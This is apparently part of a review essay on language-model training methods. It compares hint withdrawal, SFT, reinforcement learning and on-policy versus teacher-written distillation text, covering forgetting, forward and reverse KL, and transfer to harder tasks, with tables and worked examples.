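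In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model divided each solution into steps and scored each one by how hard it was to find and how much the rest of the solution depended on it. A student model with 1.5 billion weights received the most important steps as hints, with more hints for harder problems. After a set number of attempts at a problem, the program removed the least important remaining hint, until none were left.

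The student averaged 62.6 per cent on six mathematics tests when the hints were gradually withdrawn and 60.8 per cent when they stayed. It scored higher with withdrawal on all six, so chance is a less likely explanation. But withdrawal also gave the student practice at solving the same problems without help, which it did not get when the hints stayed. The gain might come from that practice rather than from withdrawing the hints gradually. Qu and colleagues' equal mixture of aided and unaided problems provides such practice without gradual withdrawal.

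The clearest evidence for withdrawal comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*. When a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, it reads the reference solution and writes four hints for itself. It then makes eight new attempts with each hint. The program does not shorten the hints. Instead, it reduces the weight of the aided attempts in training as fewer problems fail completely:

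weight = c × [failed groups / (failed groups + mixed groups)]⁵, up to a maximum of 1

Here c is a constant, failed groups contain no correct attempts, and mixed groups contain both correct and wrong attempts. Below the maximum, halving the share in brackets divides the weight by 32. The table gives unaided scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over nine mathematics tests.

| Weight of the aided attempts | Average score |
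|---|---|
| No aided attempts (GRPO) | 47.6 |
| Constant | 45.0 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.3 |
| Falls exponentially in stages | 51.3 |
| Falls as fewer problems fail completely | 53.8 |

With a constant weight, help was worse than no help. The updates from aided and unaided attempts often pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so getting better at using hints did little to help solve the original problems. More hints per problem sped up progress at first but led to a decline later.

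This seems to conflict with the success of fixed beginnings in *POPE*, but the proportions of aided practice were very different. *POPE* used one aided problem for every unaided one, while in *Teach to Learn* the model made 32 aided attempts at each failed problem after only eight unaided ones. *Teach to Learn* also tested only one constant weight, and a smaller one might have done less harm.

The straight-line schedule barely improved on GRPO, so withdrawing help was not enough unless the timing suited the model. Similarly, students did better with the adaptive tutor than with the fixed timetable. *ADHint* (2025) also reports lower scores when a preset schedule replaced hints adjusted to each problem's difficulty. In *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025), a small Qwen model averaged between 24.0 and 31.7 per cent in mathematics with four fixed hint lengths, 32.1 with random lengths, and 34.2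 when the program chose the length for each problem. Some of that advantage comes from giving different problems different amounts of help, which a teacher could do without reducing help over time.

The fading prediction therefore holds only partly. Models do better when help is withdrawn during training, especially if the withdrawal follows their progress, but a fixed mixture of aided and unaided practice can also work well. It is less clear whether the withdrawal has to be gradual. A direct test would stop all help at once for one copy of a model and reduce it slowly for another, with the same number of aided and unaided attempts for both.

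## Does it matter who wrote the training text?

As a model gets less help, it writes more of its own training text. Many researchers think this is valuable in itself. They believe a model generalises further and forgets less when it trains on text it has just written than when it trains on anyone else's. The transfer prediction, a narrower form of this claim, is that learning from one's own attempts has a larger advantage on altered tasks than on familiar ones.

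### Altered rules

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, a model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, so the hand J, Q, 8, 4 has the solution 10 + 10 + 8 − 4. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needs a different solution, such as (11 − 8) × (12 − 4). The prompt states the rule each time. In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It answers with compass points during training and with "left" and "right" in the test.

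Chu and colleagues also changed the pictures by recolouring the cards or moving the routes from New York to other cities. They started from a Llama model with 11 billion weights that had already been through some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. The table gives the percentage correct on the altered tasks. For new directions, this is the percentage of single steps that were correct.

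| Altered task | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with pictures, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as pictures, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with pictures, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

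More SFT made the model worse on every altered task, while reinforcement learning improved it on all of them. On the familiar rules, Chu and colleagues single out only the card game with pictures as one where SFT fell well short. The two methods therefore differed mainly on altered tasks, which is consistent with the transfer prediction.

However, the two methods differed in feedback as well as in who wrote the text. In reinforcement learning, a checking program commented on each answer, and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the text version of the card game with new values by 5.99 points with ten checks per problem, but by only 0.48 points with one. Much of what transferred may have been the habit of revising an answer after feedback, which the model could not practise when learning from demonstrations.

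Reinforcement learning also depended on the demonstrations. Without any SFT, every run on the card game failed, because the original model wrote long, rambling answers that the program could not score. But too much SFT did damage that reinforcement learning could not undo, as in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much models forget when they learn new tasks. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested both on unrelated skills. Because the amount of forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Reinforcement learning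 left the old skills almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost old skills, with the largest losses when the new task was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning finds the ones closest to what the model already does. Suppose a weak model solves 2(x + 3) = 14 by expanding the bracket in 15 per cent of its attempts and by dividing first in 10 per cent, and fails in the rest. Training that rewards only correct answers can make each method four times as likely, which raises the shares to 60 and 40 per cent and keeps the ratio between them the same.

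The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this has moved the model. It is the average, over the solutions the trained model writes, of

log(new probability) − log(old probability)

Here the distance is log 4, or 1.39, and no model that always solves the equation can be closer to the original. If an expert's demonstrations always expand the bracket and the model copies them perfectly, the distance is log(1 / 0.15), or 1.90. If the demonstrations always use a method that the original model would choose once in 1,000 attempts, the distance is 6.9. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 ends at the closest model that is always correct.

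One test of the idea used a small network that is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digit task, explained 93 per cent of the variation in forgetting. A version that averages over the original network's answers, rather than the retrained network's, explained 96 per cent, and 71 per cent in the language models. Changes in the small network's weights explained at most 58 per cent.

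This supports the idea that the training text's closeness to the original model matters, which is a separate question from who wrote it. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network the correct labels closest to its existing answers, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. The learner did not write its own training data in either case.

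They also found that penalising wrong answers is not why reinforcement learning forgets less. On the chemistry questions, a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that penalised another model's wrong answers behaved much like SFT.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the resistance to forgetting to on-policy data, but closeness doesn't easily explain one of its results. SFT on samples from the original model still led to severe forgetting, even though that text should match the original model as closely as any text could. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set makes the model assign too much probability to those particular answers. SFT caused less forgetting when the model wrote new samples at the start of each pass through the data, or when the samples came from a reinforcement learning run. Training can therefore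 get some of the benefit without generating new text at every step.

### Replies that blame the demonstrations or the settings

The survey of SFT by Yu and colleagues cites evidence that SFT can generalise, helped by long solutions, good data, a strong starting model and enough training. It also cites evidence that smaller learning rates protect performance on unfamiliar tasks, and that SFT with varied prompts can generalise better than reinforcement learning. In one of the studies it cites, performance on unfamiliar tasks fell at first and recovered as SFT continued, so an experiment that stopped early would have found only the harm. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* found the opposite, with performance rising at first and then falling.

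The point about prompts applies to the card game. If every demonstration counts a jack as 10, a model can fit them all without using the rule in the prompt. Demonstrations with several rules would make that impossible. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering the examples used for SFT to narrow the gap in vision-language models.

Other fixes change the loss. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT is mathematically a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward for a demonstration is 1 divided by the model's probability of writing it. SFT therefore pushes the model most strongly towards the text that is least like its own. A solution that the model would write once in four attempts gets a reward of 4, and one it would write once in 1,000 attempts gets 1,000. Reinforcement learning with a checker would give both a reward of 1.

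*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces this pull by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token before training. Earlier methods used the model's current probability, so tokens that were already likely got large updates and became even more likely. Switching to the original probabilities raised pass@16 by almost 15 points for a 7B mathematics model.

Wang and colleagues argue that their weights protect knowledge from pretraining, but one of their experiments gives reason to doubt this. They trained a Llama model on 10,000 medical questions. Its average score on three medical tests was 31.4 per cent before training, 33.4 after ordinary SFT and 35.8 with the new weights. Training only on the half of the tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probabilities raised the score to 35.7, while training only on the other half lowered it to 30.6.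 If staying close to the original model were the main benefit, training on the most probable tokens should have worked best.

These replies show that SFT can generalise better than it did in the card game. They don't settle whether authorship matters, because they change the demonstrations or the loss but not the author.

### Forward and reverse KL

Comparisons of teacher-written and student-written text usually change the loss as well. In distillation, the loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it can do so in two directions. If T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, then

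forward KL = sum over all tokens of T(v) × log[T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = sum over all tokens of S(v) × log[S(v) / T(v)]

Forward KL gives most weight to the tokens that are most likely under the teacher, and reverse KL to those most likely under the student. Suppose a solution to 2(x + 3) = 14 can begin with the token "Expand", "Divide" or "Subtract", and "Subtract" usually leads to a mistake. One student nearly always begins with "Expand", and another spreads its probability widely.

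| | Teacher | Narrow student | Scattered student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expand" | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| "Divide" | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| "Subtract" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Forward KL from teacher | 0 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Reverse KL from teacher | 0 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The scattered student is closer to the teacher in forward KL, because the narrow student almost never uses a method that the teacher often uses. The narrow student is closer in reverse KL, because the scattered student often begins with a step the teacher avoids.

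The direction also affects how quickly a student can recover a missing method. Forward KL pushes up the raw score of "Divide" with a strength of T − S, or 0.34 for the narrow student. Reverse KL pushes with a strength of only about 0.04, because its push includes the student's own probability of 0.01 as a factor. Reverse KL can also produce extremely large updates when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none.

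The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same distinction to explain why SFT and reinforcement learning behave differently. SFT corresponds to forward KL because it averages over the dataset's text, while reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL because it averages over the model's own text. Distillation usually pairs forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, but a developer who has the teacher's full probabilities can use either loss with either text.

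### Changing the author and nothing else

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used this freedom to vary who wrote the training text independently of the loss. Their main students were Llama models with 1 billion weights, and the teachers were Llama models with 8 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown with three numbers, with a specially trained teacher for each.

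The experiment covered every combination of two training-text authors, two directions of KL and two learning rates (0.00001 and 0.00005). Each combination had three runs of 150 training steps.

Who wrote the training text made almost no difference to the best accuracy, which averaged 72 per cent over the three tasks with the student's text and 73 per cent with the teacher's. The choice of loss function mattered far more. With forward KL, accuracy was between 71 and 73 per cent regardless of the author or learning rate, while with reverse KL it ranged from 35 to 72 per cent.

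Who wrote the training text also had little effect on forgetting, which depended mainly on the learning rate. The average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the low rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high rate. When Piskorz and colleagues tried more learning rates on Countdown, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison, the opposite of what the on-policy claim predicts.

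Researchers have also credited on-policy training with changing fewer of a model's weights. Here too the learning rate mattered most. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the weights stayed practically the same at the low rate, compared with between 52 and 60 per cent at the high one. Shenfeld and colleagues had already traced this supposed benefit to rounding. Their usual number format was too coarse to record very small changes. When they used a finer format, no weights stayed unchanged, and performance was the same.

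The teachers and students wrote different text, so similarity between their texts doesn't explain why the author made no difference. On average, the teachers assigned about 90 per cent probability to each token of their own text, but only about 20 per cent to each token the untrained students wrote.

Piskorz and colleagues then mixed the two models' probabilities to produce text ranging from the student's style to the teacher's, including some that exaggerated one or the other. With forward KL, accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80 per cent for every mixture. With reverse KL and the low learning rate, accuracy was much higher when the text was weighted towards the student's style. A likely reason, based on the formulas, is that in text the student would not have written, the teacher often gives high probability to tokens to which the student gives very little, and reverse KL barely raises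 the student's probability for those tokens.

So a developer who uses reverse KL has a good reason to train on the student's text, but that reason comes from the loss. Someone who compared only the two usual pairings of loss and text could easily mistake it for a general advantage of learning from one's own attempts.

Who wrote the training text did affect what else the student learned. In a separate experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Every kind of training made the student answer in Spanish too, except reverse KL on the student's own text, which left it answering mostly in English. The student began its solutions in English, and the teacher could still score possible continuations.

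### Harder problems

The student's own text had one clear advantage in accuracy that did not depend on the loss. Piskorz and colleagues tested models trained on three-number Countdown problems on four-number problems, without further training. Training on text closer to the student's own raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points with either direction of KL. With forward KL, who wrote the text had made little difference on three-number problems, so the larger gap on four-number problems fits the transfer prediction. With reverse KL, the student's text had already helped on three-number problems, so its advantage on four-number problems is weaker support for the prediction. The forward-KL result is also better evidence than the card game, because the teacher, the loss and the learning rate were the same for both kinds of text.

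Compounding errors may explain the advantage, since a student trained on its own text has received the teacher's guidance on how to continue after its mistakes. Piskorz and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The advantage did not reliably last. After the same models trained for another 300 steps with RLVR on four-number problems, the best results came from those that had learned from the teacher's text, even though some of these started near zero. Some models trained with reverse KL at the low learning rate improved quickly before their rewards collapsed.

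This may be because a narrow student has fewer alternatives to explore. Forward KL had also produced higher pass@10 scores on the three-number problems. But teacher-written text with reverse KL at the high learning rate also did well in the end, so variety is probably not the full explanation.

### A larger student with several teachers

A comparison on a much larger model did favour the student's text. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined five specialists trained from the same original model into one vision-language model with 30 billion weights. The specialists covered areas such as science, reading documents and operating a computer screen. They first averaged the changes that training had made to the specialists' weights. The resulting merged student scored an average of 67.6 on 19 tests. They then trained it for 50 updates, using the relevant specialist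 as the teacher for each question.

| Training text | Average | Science and mathematics | General visual questions | Finding items on a screen | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the teachers | 68.6 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 78.5 | 55.5 |
| Written by the student | 69.8 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 78.3 | 57.1 |

Both runs used the same questions in the same order, the same teachers and the same loss. Each ran only once, but the 1.2-point gap between them is probably real. Retesting the same model changed the average by at most 0.1 points, and two runs of a similar setup with different random seeds differed by less than that.

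This result does not contradict the smaller experiments, because both runs used reverse KL, the loss that works better with the student's text. Chang and colleagues tried forward KL only on the student's text, where it scored 69.4. They did not test forward KL on the teachers' text, a combination that did as well as any other in Piskorz and colleagues' main comparison. They also cite another group's finding that well-tuned training on teachers' text matched on-policy distillation for text-only specialists.

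Other choices mattered at least as much as authorship. Having the teacher score only the token the student wrote, instead of supplying probabilities for the whole vocabulary, lowered the average from 69.4 to 68.1 in otherwise matched runs. Starting from the original model instead of the merged one lowered the result after 50 updates by 3.3 points.

Student-written text also takes more computation, because the student has to write new solutions before every update, while a teacher can write its solutions once and a developer can reuse them. A gain of about one point may or may not be worth the extra computation. The gain might also shrink with longer training, because the student-written run stopped improving after 50 updates and Chang and colleagues did not continue the teacher-written run beyond that point.

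### Why the comparisons disagree

In distillation, the model learns to match the teacher's probabilities whoever wrote the text, so the author mostly affects how the model reaches that goal. A reward for correct answers sets no such fixed goal. Reinforcement learning can therefore settle on whichever correct solutions are closest to the model's habits, while SFT trains the model to match the demonstrations even if they are far from those habits. This may be why Shenfeld and colleagues, whose comparison changed both the goal and the author, found a large difference in forgetting, while Piskorz and colleagues, who changed only the author, found almost none.

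Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for their SFT runs, so bad settings alone probably don't explain the forgetting they saw. But distance from the original model may not fully explain forgetting either. When Piskorz and colleagues trained student models with forward KL, the students reached similar accuracy at both learning rates but forgot far more at the high rate. Shenfeld and colleagues' rule would predict similar forgetting if these similarly accurate students had moved about equally far from the original model on the new task.

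The density of the feedback also limits what an experiment can compare. A teacher can supply probabilities for any text, regardless of who wrote it. Checking the final answer is useful mainly on the model's own attempts, because an expert's solutions nearly all pass and so provide little contrast between success and failure. RLVR therefore depends on the model's own text, and an experiment can't change the author without also changing how the method works.

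Both distillation studies also used teachers closely related to their students, so the finding that authorship hardly matters may not apply to text from another company's model. Such text may use methods and a style that the student would rarely choose, and Shenfeld and colleagues' warning about distant demonstrations applies most strongly to it.

The solutions in Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments were short, averaging about 94 to 135 tokens. When they tried mathematics problems whose solutions averaged 622 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the best result. Scores across the combinations ranged from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent. That fits the idea that mistakes matter more in longer work, but they ran each combination only once and reported its best score during training. Agents that work for hours write far longer texts, so the advantage of learning from their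 own attempts could be larger for them.

### The transfer advantage in models and in students

Forward KL's advantage on harder Countdown problems resembles a finding from research on productive failure. Students who attempted a problem before the lesson did better on transfer but no better on familiar calculations. In both cases, the benefit would not have shown up in a test of the trained skill alone.

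However, the training was very different. Kapur's students worked without being told which ideas were right and then had a lesson. The Countdown models received a teacher's probabilities for every token they wrote, which is more like practice with a tutor who corrects each step. That kind of practice gave Reed and colleagues' algebra students no advantage over studying examples.

The studies also tested different kinds of transfer. Four-number Countdown is a longer version of the same puzzle, whereas Kapur's students had to apply the idea of spread to an unfamiliar question, such as which of two top students deserved a prize. The altered card game is closer to Kapur's test, but the methods tried on it differed in too many other ways for a clear comparison.

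The later stages are also hard to compare because the students' advantage appeared after a lesson that both groups received, while the models' advantage became unreliable after RLVR, which is further practice. To reproduce the classroom design, researchers could train one copy of a model on its own text and another on the teacher's, give both the same demonstrations of four-number problems, and then test them on five-number problems.
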